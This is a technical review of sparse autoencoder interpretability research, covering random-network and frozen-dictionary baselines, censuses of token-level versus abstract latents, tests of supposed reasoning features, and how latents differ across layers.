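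One control trains an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights, which tests how much the scores depend on what the language model learned. Another keeps the trained language model but fixes part of the SAE at random values, which tests how much the scores depend on the SAE's training. The results are easy to confuse, but a partly random SAE is still trained on activations from a trained model, so its latents may be readable because the model has already grouped similar texts together.

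### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of the Pythia models, a public series of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random ones:

- In one version, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix.
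- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.
- The third version used Pythia's own saved weights from before training began.

They also built a control that should fail, using the trained model but replacing a token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token occurred. The token "vegetables", for example, never had the same vector twice.

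The team drew 100 random latents from each dictionary, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the labels. The main score was a version of fuzzing that measures how often the judge ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The paper plots these results as curves, but an appendix gives individual scores for 16 random latents from each of several versions of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. The table summarizes four of these versions, using an illustrative cut-off of 0.8.

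| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean fuzzing score | Latents scoring at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 10 of 16 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 13 of 16 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 13 of 16 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.49 | 0 of 16 |

The difference between 10 and 13 could easily be due to chance. Still, anyone who audited one of these random networks with this test and cut-off would report that about 80% of its latents were interpretable.

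The similarity did not depend much on the SAE setup. It held across several dictionary widths and with a billion training tokens instead of 100 million. On Pythia-1B, even a tiny dictionary with four active latents per token got similar autointerp scores, although its reconstructions were much worse.

Some labels are odd. For example, one latent from a random model scored 0.946 with a label about polite expressions of gratitude, although the texts displayed for it share only the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and "parcourez". The latent may also fire on expressions of thanks that aren't displayed, but a reader who saw only the score would have no reason to suspect a problem. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a discussion of the paper, one commenter reported that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid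 but thought the automated labeling and scoring partly explained them. That seems right, though the noise control rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the judge gives everything a high score.

Heap et al. now interpret their result more cautiously. The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The 2026 version, retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, says that the scores "can be" surprisingly similar "under certain conditions", and that this does not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features.

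The narrower claim is much better supported. Similar scores on a test don't show that two dictionaries contain similar features.

### The shuffled one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023 and reached a more favorable conclusion. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a period. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and the team could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

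Both studies found plenty of readable single-token latents in random networks. They differ mainly in that Bricken and colleagues compared the kinds of latents, while Heap and colleagues compared scores, on which a single-token latent can do as well as an abstract one. Bricken and colleagues did not count either kind, and they knew which dictionary came from the shuffled model when they looked for interpretations, but they published the latents so that readers could check.

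The results may also depend on which part of the model is used. Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, so the current token's vector remains in the sum however random the layers are. Bricken and colleagues used MLP neurons, which receive that vector only after random weights and a ReLU have scrambled it. This could leave fewer clean single-token latents in the shuffled model, but nobody has compared the two sites using the same method.

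### Why random networks give readable latents

A random network is still a fixed function, so if "vegetables" always enters as the same vector, it always has a similar effect on the activations, and an SAE can dedicate a latent to it. The noise control removes this consistency, and the SAE's latents become uninterpretable even though the network is fully trained.

More complicated patterns can also survive. Suppose an activation vector *x* is a sum of directions, the columns of a matrix *D*, with mostly small strengths *z* and a little noise *ε*. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix *W* gives:

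$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions from *D* to *WD* but leaves the strengths *z* the same. If *z* is sparse, an SAE may be able to recover it from *Wx* as well. Any sparse structure in the embeddings can therefore pass through a random layer, at least when the layer is linear.

Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random MLP on artificial data. They made 256-dimensional vectors from 512 known features, with about five of them active at a time, and compared these vectors with Gaussian noise. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the structured inputs than the noise. After both passed through the random MLP, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that a random MLP makes its outputs fairly sparse whatever the input. Real word vectors also became easier to reconstruct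 sparsely after passing through a random MLP. Heap and colleagues did not settle whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or mostly add it.

Added sparsity can't be the only reason latents are readable, since a latent that fires on noise has no pattern for a label to describe, however rarely it fires. Sparsity probably helps, though, because a label has far fewer cases to cover when a latent fires on one token in 500 than when it fires on half of them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows how much sparsity can matter in a trained network. It used GPT-4o mini to score 100 random neurons from each of several models, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons averaged 0.667 in an ordinary model and 0.866 in a model of the same width where only a few neurons could be active at once.

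### Dictionaries with random parts

The simplest random dictionary is an untrained one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues included a JumpReLU SAE with its initial random weights in their comparison of encoders on Gemma 2 9B. Each of its latents was a random direction in the residual stream with a threshold. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explained each latent and then predicted its activations. The predictions correlated with the true activations much less than they did for trained SAEs, but the average correlation was clearly above zero.

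This was a lenient test, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanation, though it could no longer see the activations. But the older BERT study gives reason to expect an above-zero score, since its annotators found patterns in most random directions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, went further by training SAEs with some parts fixed. Most of their experiments used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

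- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction is at least 0.8 (1 would mean no movement).
- A frozen encoder keeps the weights that determine each latent's raw score at random values, so that the SAE can learn only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

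The interpretability test used 200 random alive latents from each dictionary, with every dictionary at an L0 of 160. GPT-4o mini labeled each latent from up to 15 top-activating texts, then judged whether the latent activated on 100 more texts, half of which did activate it. The score was the share it judged correctly. With a BatchTopK encoder, the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Excluding dead latents made little difference because at most about 1% of the latents in any of these dictionaries were dead.

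#### How random the frozen dictionaries are

The soft-frozen dictionary has learned a great deal, so the close match between 0.90 and 0.88 is less damning than it looks. Its encoder trains freely and determines when a latent fires, which is all this interpretability test measures. The decoder can learn too, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature orthogonal to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction with a similarity of 0.6 is very strongly aligned with the feature.

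Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 for a good reason. In one ordinary JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had already reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most directions had barely moved. They suggest that SAEs get much of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. They also calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more to any of the random starting directions. The soft-frozen dictionary is therefore very unlikely to contain a close copy of the feature's direction, but a latent can fire on the right texts without being a close copy.

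The frozen encoder is a much better test of how many latents would be readable by chance. Each latent fires on the tokens that lie furthest along a random direction, which with an L0 of 160 is about one token in 460 on average. If 60 of the 200 latents scored above 0.7, the 95% Wilson interval for that share is 24% to 37%. So a substantial minority of random directions in a trained model can pass a moderately demanding test.

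Training still makes a large difference. Scores cannot exceed 1, so a fully trained dictionary with an average of 0.90 must have at least two-thirds of its latents above 0.7. The random encoder's rate was therefore less than half the trained rate. Even so, the random baseline is high enough that a pass rate of 30% on this test would be unimpressive.

Korznikov and colleagues also describe latents in the restricted dictionaries for future events and deadlines, for measurements, and for words about kindness. They take these as evidence that abstract latents can appear without learned directions. However, the examples came from the best-scoring latents in each sample, so they are weak evidence of how common such latents are in partly random dictionaries.

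#### The other measures

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs on several other tests. In one, a classifier uses the single best latent for a concept such as a text's sentiment or programming language. The trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.72 and the best frozen one 0.69. In another, researchers swap latent values to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The scores on this test were 0.72 and 0.73, respectively.

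Those comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each test. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.73 on editing facts and 0.66 on classification, while the frozen decoder scored 0.55 on editing and 0.69 on classification. Across all the models, layers and encoders in the main comparison, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs each. It would be fairer to say that the baselines come surprisingly close to fully trained SAEs than that they match them.

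Close scores still make these tests hard to rely on. As Korznikov and colleagues point out, the best of 73,728 latents will often match a concept well by chance. A good match is therefore weak evidence that the SAE's training produced it. The editing test also has little power in some settings. At layer 19 of the same model, every dictionary, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each measure. This would take little compute for small models and would make published scores much easier to interpret. They also report that three of the four encoder types recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in one artificial dataset, but that result concerns coverage.

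### What random controls leave standing

Subtracting a control's pass rate from the trained model's may not give the share of latents that are learned. Suppose 80% of latents pass in a trained model and 60% in a random one. The trained model's 80% could be 60% token latents and 20% abstract ones, or 10% token latents and 70% abstract ones, because the latents that pass in one dictionary need not correspond to those that pass in the other. A random-model control shows that the pass rate can't distinguish these cases, but it doesn't show which is true.

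There is some evidence that the trained dictionaries contain something extra. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens usually had worse scores. The trained version had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their labels well, as one would expect of abstract features. In the two deepest layers shown in the appendix, the trained model's four latents averaged only 0.71, compared with 0.94 for the random model that kept its embeddings. Four latents are very few, but the curves for 100 latents also show the trained model's scores falling in later layers. If deeper latents are more abstract and so harder to label, the score could drop even when the model has learned more.

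Causal tests provide separate evidence. SAE training ignores a latent's effects on the output, so Bricken and colleagues argue that sensible effects must be a property of the model. When they forced a latent to a high value, the generated text matched the latent's interpretation. A random transformer can't pass this test because it doesn't produce sensible text. It could have a clean latent for "vegetables", but turning that latent up would not make it write about food.

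The frozen dictionaries complicate this argument but do not refute it. They scored well at editing facts when applied to a trained language model, and the test involves learning which combination of latents to swap. Partly random directions can jointly carry the information about a city's country even if none of them does so alone. Success at editing is therefore weak evidence for the labels of individual latents. Steering with one latent, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, tests a label more directly, but none of these studies compared single-latent steering between trained and frozen dictionaries on a random sample.

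## Shares of token, syntax and formatting features and of abstract concepts

A latent for the word "vegetables" and a latent for plans that go wrong can get the same interpretability score, so measuring how common each kind is requires classifying a random sample of latents by what they respond to. The most direct attempt, from September 2026, found that 17.2% of the latents in one ordinary dictionary responded to a meaning or function that no surface pattern could explain. This figure depends heavily on where the researchers drew the line between surface and meaning.

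### Kinds of feature

The table below lists kinds of latents, ordered roughly from wording to meaning. The last column gives a change to the text that should turn each latent off if its label is right.

| Kind | Example | Change that should turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "vegetables" in any text | Writing "greens" instead |
| Token in context | "the" in mathematical text | Moving "the" into a recipe |
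| Syntax | The start of a relative clause | Splitting the sentence in two |
| Formatting | Headlines in title case | Writing the headline in lower case |
| Named entity | The Golden Gate Bridge | Naming a different bridge |
| Topic | Brain sciences | Changing the subject to geology |
| Abstract relation | Giving up a plan after an obstacle | Letting the plan succeed |

Features for single tokens, syntax and formatting are easy to classify as surface features, and those for abstract relations as abstract, but the kinds in between are harder to place. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues noted many token-in-context features in their one-layer model, including one for "the" in mathematics and one for "<" in HTML. Such a latent activates on a particular token in text about a particular subject, so it could reasonably count as either a token feature or a topic feature.

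Some latents don't fit any of these kinds. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts latents that fire on a large share of tokens into six classes. These classes include latents that track a token's position within a sentence or paragraph, latents that promote words with the same first letter, and latents that mainly affect how certain the model's prediction is.

Papers also use the same words for different kinds of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls a latent "semantic" if the tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few of them. One example is "http", "HTTP" and "https", which most people would call variants of one token. The share of "semantic" features in that paper would therefore be a poor measure of how many latents follow an abstract idea.

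### Token concentration and token entropy

Two simple statistics measure how much a latent depends on particular tokens, without anyone having to label it. Write *v*ₙ for the token at position *n* and *z*ₙ,ᵢ for the activation of latent *i* there. Token concentration is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a small set *T*ᵢ, the 30 tokens with the highest average activation:

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{n:\,v_n \in T_i} z_{n,i}}{\sum_{n} z_{n,i}}$$

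Token entropy uses only how often the latent fires on each token. If π is the share of its firings that fall on token *v*, then:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} \pi_i(v)\,\ln \pi_i(v)$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on 200 tokens has an entropy of ln 200, or about 5.3.

A latent with low entropy may still depend on more than the token. The latent for "the" in mathematics has an entropy of 0 and a concentration of 1, the same as a latent that fires on every "the". A latent for a narrow topic can also have a high concentration, because 30 words may cover most of what people write about the topic. Concentration may also be 1 only because the corpus was too small for the latent to fire on more than 30 different tokens.

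A high entropy can be just as misleading. Suppose one latent fires equally on 200 words from brain science, and another fires equally on 200 tokens that contain the letters "ou". Both have an entropy of 5.3 and a concentration of 15%, even though the first follows a topic and the second follows a spelling pattern.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and compared latents that reappeared in nearly every run with latents that reappeared in almost none. Among the latents that fired on many different tokens, the stable ones often represented concepts that can be expressed in many ways, while the unstable ones often represented word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable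 ones. Neither figure is a share of the whole dictionary, because more than a third of the latents belonged to neither group.

### Counting single-token latents

The number of latents counted as single-token depends heavily on how strict the definition is. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined each latent's 20 strongest activations. They counted a latent as single-token if at least 60% of these activations fell on one word, the second-strongest was at least 30% weaker than the strongest, and the token began a word. In the dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, 364 latents met these criteria, 91% of them in the first layer.

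The paper reports this share as 1.48%, but it divides a count from twelve layers by the number of latents in one layer. The share of all 294,912 latents is 0.12%. Without the whole-word requirement, 4,227 latents pass, or 1.4% of the total.

Even the larger figure probably far underestimates how many latents depend on one token. Taken literally, the rule about the two strongest activations excludes the most consistent token latents. A latent that fired on "vegetables" at 10.0, 9.9 and 9.8 in its three strongest texts would fail because the top two values are too close together. The strict rule is useful for collecting clear examples for experiments, but it can't establish that token features are rare.

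### A census of 1,000 random latents

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified randomly chosen latents by content. Their ordinary dictionary had 65,536 latents, a BatchTopK encoder and an average of 128 active latents per token. They trained it on layer 21 of Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using a billion tokens.

They drew 1,000 latents uniformly at random and collected ten passages that strongly activated each one, all from different documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash, another language model, then gave each latent a level without knowing which kind of dictionary it came from:

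| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages |
| 1 | A single surface rule, regardless of context, explains at least eight |
| 2 | One shared meaning or function explains six or more of the passages better than any other rule |

Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, boilerplate, markup, punctuation, local syntax and the spelling of programming commands. A latent counted as high-level only if it reached level 2, it matched at least six passages, and no surface rule was sufficient by itself.

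Of the 1,000 latents, 172 passed as abstract. The 95% Wilson interval is 15.0% to 19.7%, so the dictionary should contain roughly 10,000 to 13,000 abstract latents. That is enough to fill a large gallery, even though only about one in six latents is abstract. Dead latents hardly affect the rate, because almost every latent had fired within the previous ten million tokens.

#### The other 828 latents

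The 83% failure rate covers both latents with no clear pattern and latents with a clear surface pattern. Wang and colleagues did not publish the split, so the share of surface features could be well below 83%. If 200 of the 828 failed latents had no clear pattern, about 63% of the dictionary would be surface features, and the dictionary would be mostly readable but shallow. If 600 had none, the share would be only 23%, and most of the dictionary would be unreadable.

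The rubric itself would make the split uncertain. A surface rule that covers six or seven of the ten passages covers too many for level 0 and too few for level 1, so the judge has to misclassify the latent. The judge also saw no passages on which the latent was off, so the test could not detect an overly broad rule. For example, "contains the word 'the'" is far too broad for the mathematical "the" latent but would fit all ten of its passages.

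The published instructions don't mention marking the token on which a latent fired. Without marks, a judge could easily miss that ten long passages all activated the latent at a semicolon, and call the latent unexplained. All ten passages also came from strong activations, so a latent could pass even if it fired more weakly on a mixture of unrelated things. The paper reports no human check of the grades, so the Wilson interval measures only sampling error.

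#### How showcased features would be graded

The Golden Gate Bridge latent, the most famous SAE feature, would probably fail this test. Its ten strongest passages would presumably all mention the bridge, and a named entity counts as a surface rule, so it would get level 1 even though it also fires on photographs of the bridge and descriptions of it in other languages. The Arabic-script latent would also fail, but more justifiably, because a script is a surface feature of text.

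The latent for tourist attractions would probably pass, because its passages would name different places that share an idea. The code error latent probably would too, since a misspelled variable and a division by zero have little wording in common. The brain sciences latent is harder to predict, because the judge was told not to accept "generic topical consistency" as a rule, and it isn't obvious when a topic is specific enough to count as a concept.

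Many named entities are just names, so counting them as surface features is defensible. But a latent that responds to a person's name, nickname and description detects more than a particular string of letters. The 17.2% therefore doesn't measure how many latents are as impressive as the Golden Gate Bridge one. Counting all named entities as abstract would raise the rate, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

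### Dictionaries trained on longer passages

Wang and colleagues ran the census to test their own method. Their Mean-Chunk dictionary averages the activation vectors over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and learns to reconstruct the average, rather than encoding each token separately. With the same model, width and training text, 348 of 1,000 random latents passed (34.8%, with an interval of 32% to 38%).

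Averaging should weaken details that occur only once. In a passage of 128 tokens, a detail present at one token contributes 1/128 of its strength to the average, while a topic present at every token keeps its full strength. Repeated wording and formatting can still remain in the average, and nearly two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk latents failed the census.

The difference between 17.2% and 34.8% is far too large to be due to sampling, and hiding the source of each latent from the judge protects against simple favoritism. The test may still suit the new method better, because the judge looks for what whole passages have in common. A Mean-Chunk latent encodes something close to that, whereas an ordinary latent responds to one token in its context. Wang and colleagues also had a reason to prefer a measure on which ordinary dictionaries did badly. Their result is good evidence that pooling produces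 more latents with a shared meaning across passages, but weaker evidence that an ordinary dictionary has so few abstract latents.

Other researchers have tried to reduce surface features in different ways. Temporal SAEs reconstruct each token but train part of the dictionary to respond similarly to neighboring tokens. Only 16.8% of their latents passed in the same census, so encouraging this consistency was not enough to raise the share. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average activations over a whole dialogue turn to find high-level features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns how long each latent's activity should last. Among selected latents, the long-lasting ones fired in coherent contexts, while the short-lived ones fired on particular strings, syntax or templates.

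*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives the dictionary a separate way to reconstruct each token's identity, so that latents don't have to do it. To count latents that still depended on tokens, the researchers ran each token through the model by itself, preceded only by the start-of-text marker. Fewer than 5% of latents fired on even one of these inputs. In a small blind comparison on GPT-2, the tokenized SAE's latents seemed about as consistent as ordinary ones and noticeably more complex. The paper acknowledges that its list of examples is cherry-picked.

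### Supposed reasoning features

A latent that seems to activate on an abstract process may actually activate on the words that usually accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for reasoning. They used a common method of finding "reasoning features", which compares activations on worked-out reasoning and on ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 latents with the largest difference.

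In the 14 main combinations, between 30% and 78% of these latents had a token concentration above 0.5. The method selects latents that separate two kinds of text, and reasoning text is full of words such as "wait" and "let", so these shares don't estimate how many latents in a whole dictionary depend on tokens. The share also varied with the text used to select latents. In the same dictionary for layer 22 of Google's Gemma-3-12B, it was 30% with difficult mathematics problems and 73% with questions on general subjects.

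#### Inserting cue words

High concentration alone doesn't prove that the words cause a latent to fire, so Ma and colleagues tested that directly:

1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the latent fires most strongly in reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text, in eight different ways, such as putting three tokens at the start or replacing random words.
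3. Compare activations on 500 passages with the insertions and 500 without, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation.
4. Classify the latent by the insertion method that had the largest effect.

Latents with a *d* of at least 0.8 counted as "token-driven", and those with a *d* from 0.2 up to 0.8 counted as partially or weakly token-driven. Together, the three groups made up between 45% and 90% of the latents, while the token-driven group alone made up between 23% and 66%.

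The lower figures are a better guide to how many of these latents are mostly cue detectors. At a *d* of 0.2, activations with and without the insertion still overlap heavily, and a latent could respond slightly to "wait" but much more to an actual change of plan. The results also varied between models, and in additional tests on two Gemma 2 models, 1% to 8% of the selected latents were strongly token-driven.

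For latents that did not respond to insertions, Gemini 3 Pro tried to find counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning text that strongly activated the latent, and paraphrased reasoning text until the latent nearly stopped firing. None of the 248 latents tested this way met the paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. One fired on phrases such as "To do this, I first need to", but also on directions for tourists crossing a jungle.

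That latent seems to respond to a way of arranging steps toward a goal, rather than to reasoning in general or to a single token. This puts it somewhere between syntax and an abstract relation. The test for a reasoning latent was also very demanding, since a latent had to withstand up to ten rounds of attempts to find counterexamples. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that some latents could respond to both reasoning and its usual wording. Their results give a strong reason not to label a latent "reasoning" just because it fires more on reasoning text, but they don't show that the dictionaries contain no information about reasoning.

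Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with backtracking, which means changing a plan after it fails. They chose the best backtracking latent in each dictionary and tested it on passages rewritten to describe a change of plan without the usual cue words. The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of them, while the ordinary and Temporal latents each detected less than 5%. The detection threshold allowed false alarms on up to 5% of ordinary documents, so those two latents did no better than guessing. However, the test was especially difficult for them because the rewriting removed words known to activate them.

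### Why reconstruction favors surface details

An SAE lowers its error by reproducing the activation vector. A token's vector contains information about the token itself, its spelling, its place in the sentence and the meaning of the text. Every token has an identity to reconstruct, but only a few take part in any particular abstract relation. A latent that captures part of the token's identity can therefore reduce error enough to be included in the dictionary, even if nobody would find it interesting. Wang and colleagues argue that these token details compete with meaning for a limited number of active latents.

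Ma and colleagues describe another reason, using a simplified model of reasoning text. Suppose its activation vectors always contain one cue direction with strength *a*. They also contain a part that varies with the phrasing and the steps, with total size *b* spread randomly over *k* − 1 other directions. Even if the dictionary has a separate latent for every direction, an L1 penalty with weight λ shrinks each coefficient *x*ⱼ:

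$$z_j = \operatorname{sign}(x_j)\,\max\!\left(|x_j| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

With *a* = *b* = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 varying directions, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1 in size, and the penalty sets every one below 0.25 to zero, so only about one in 80 remains. Measured by the sum of squares, 56% of the cue remains, compared with less than 2% of the varying part. A similar result holds for TopK encoders, because a few active latents can't represent something spread over many directions.

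The calculation explains how an SAE could keep "wait" and lose most of the reasoning around it, but it assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If all reasoning texts shared such a direction, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". Whether they do has to be tested, and in the census, ordinary training produced at least some latents with a shared meaning across different passages.

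### Why surface features may still matter

A language model predicts tokens, and representing the tokens it has seen is useful for that. A latent for a comma or a closing bracket may be dull to read about but still necessary for predicting the next token.

Cho and colleagues removed single-token latents, whose directions closely matched the vector of one token, from the activations of several models and measured the effect on each model's score for that token. For comparison, they also removed random latents of similar strength. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer with one type of dictionary, removing the single-token latents lowered the token's score significantly more than removing the random latents did.

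Most individual effects were small. Removing a latent for an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.063 on average, which would reduce the token's odds by about 6% if nothing else changed. For numbers and digits, the average was 0.522, which would reduce the odds by about 41%. The model clearly uses some token latents, but a significant result for a layer doesn't mean that every token latent there is important.

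Surface features that do not reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary seem to matter much less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared how removing stable latents (those that reappear) and unstable ones affected GPT-2's predictions. Removing the unstable latents, which more often responded to capitalization, punctuation or pieces of words, did less damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower firing rate.

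## Differences between early, middle and late layers

The layer-21 census, like most counts of surface and abstract features, covers one layer of one model. Researchers commonly expect early layers to hold token features, middle layers to hold abstract ones, and late layers to hold features that help choose the next token. Measurements support this fairly well for early and late layers, but the evidence for middle layers is weaker. Interpretability scores don't rise or fall steadily with depth.

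### What latents respond to

In GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues found 331 of their 364 strictly defined single-token latents in layer 0, 17 in layer 1 and no more than four in any later layer. Their definition misses many token latents, so the steep drop is more informative than the counts. Their figures for Gemma 2 2B look much flatter, at 0.50% to 0.96% of latents in each of the first 12 layers, partly because they used a different rule for that model. It considers only the 1% of latents in each layer whose directions most clearly favor one token, so the figure for any layer could not be much above 1%.

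Layer 0 also differs from layer 1. About 87% of GPT-2's layer-0 latents had no latent with a similar direction in layer 1, compared with 16% between layers 1 and 2. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 83% and 52%. Cho and colleagues think layer 0 represents the token's identity before attention has added any information from other tokens.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found a similar progression in a model of medical records. In layer 0, 45.7% of latents fired on a single type of token. By layer 6, the average latent fired on 29.9 types, and only 4.4% of latents stayed within one clinical category, down from 85.3%. Still, 92.2% had more than half of their activations in one category. The SAE also reconstructed activations worst at layer 6, so some of this variety may come from a poorer dictionary rather than broader concepts.

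For Gemma 2 2B, *From Input to Output* describes layer-0 latents as often capturing pieces of words, capitalization and punctuation, layer-6 latents as capturing associations between words, and many layer-18 latents as "deep semantic features". This fits the expectation well, but the description is based on reading examples, without a count. A label can also make an early latent sound more abstract than it is. One layer-0 latent is labeled "Mswati III, monarch of Swaziland", but it could be responding mainly to the tokens in those names.

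### Reading latents from the model's weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares latents with the model's own weights, so it needs no example texts. It treats a latent as a pair: encoder weights *w*ᵢ, which read from the residual stream, and a direction *d*ᵢ, which writes to it. Two products give every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$r_i = w_i W_E^{\top}, \qquad o_i = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

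*W*_E contains the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, and *W*_U converts the final residual stream into scores for the next token. FinalNorm rescales the residual stream just before *W*_U. The first product estimates which input tokens activate the latent, and the second estimates which output tokens the latent directly promotes.

A latent passes either test if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. For the output test, the researchers set the cut-off for each of these three measures at the median for one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, and applied the same cut-offs to every layer.

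In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers passed the output test, but more than half did in the last. The input test had a high pass rate in the first layers and almost no passes after the first third of the model. This is the clearest evidence that early latents recognize tokens and late ones predict them.

In Gemma 2, pass rates on both tests were higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Gemma uses the same token vectors for input and output, and its latents tend to read and write in similar directions, so the two tests can't easily distinguish recognition from prediction. This pattern could therefore combine the two groups that appear separately in Llama.

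The shape of these curves is much more reliable than their height. On average across layers, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B passed the output test. Looser cut-offs (the 25th percentile) would raise this to 50%, and stricter ones (the 75th) would lower it to 10%. The ranking of layers by pass rate on this test hardly changed over that range. The input test's ranking was less stable, especially in Gemma 2 2B.

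#### Effects on the output

In Gemma 2 9B, removing a latent that passed the output test changed the score of its top token by a median of 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. In Llama, the median change grew from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30. Removing a latent of similar size that had failed the test changed the same score by no more than about 0.13.

Cho and colleagues found the same trend for their single-token latents in Gemma 2 2B. Removing one lowered its token's score by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early removals damaged what later layers represented 4 to 16 times as much as late removals did, depending on the model and dictionary. Part of that gap may arise because an early layer has more layers after it. Even so, a small direct effect on the output doesn't mean an early latent is unimportant.

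The tokens a latent promotes also often represent a different concept from the text that activates it. *From Input to Output* examined 215 latents for which it had good descriptions of both, and classified the two as different concepts for 70.7% of them. One layer-12 latent fires on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A layer-0 latent fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", which have no clear connection to that word.

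#### Latents in the middle

Middle-layer latents that fail the token tests may help direct attention. Each part of an attention layer, called a head, compares a query from one token with keys from that token and earlier ones to decide where to take information from. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* multiplies latent directions by the next layer's query and key weights, which gives a vector *q*ᵢ for one latent and *k*ⱼ for another. It then estimates how strongly the first would attend to the second:

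$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here *d*_head is the number of entries in each of the two vectors. The combined scores were largest in the middle layers of both Gemma models. Llama's scores were mostly negative, but they were also largest in magnitude around the middle layers. Only the differences between scores, not their signs, affect where attention goes.

Removing the latents that this method flagged as specialists changed the relevant attention far more than removing comparison latents did, with a median ratio of at least 43 for queries and 9 for keys. Specialists appeared at every depth, so middle layers are not the only ones that direct attention.

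These results don't establish that middle-layer latents are abstract, because a latent that fails both token tests could respond to an idea across different wordings, direct the model's attention, or have no clear meaning. Distinguishing these cases requires classifying random latents by content, as in the layer-21 census, at several depths of the same model.

### Interpretability scores by layer

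An early result suggested that SAEs work best near the start of a model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared the autointerp scores of SAE latents with those of directions found by other methods, using 150 from each method. The SAE latents' advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, they scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the final layer their advantage was minimal.

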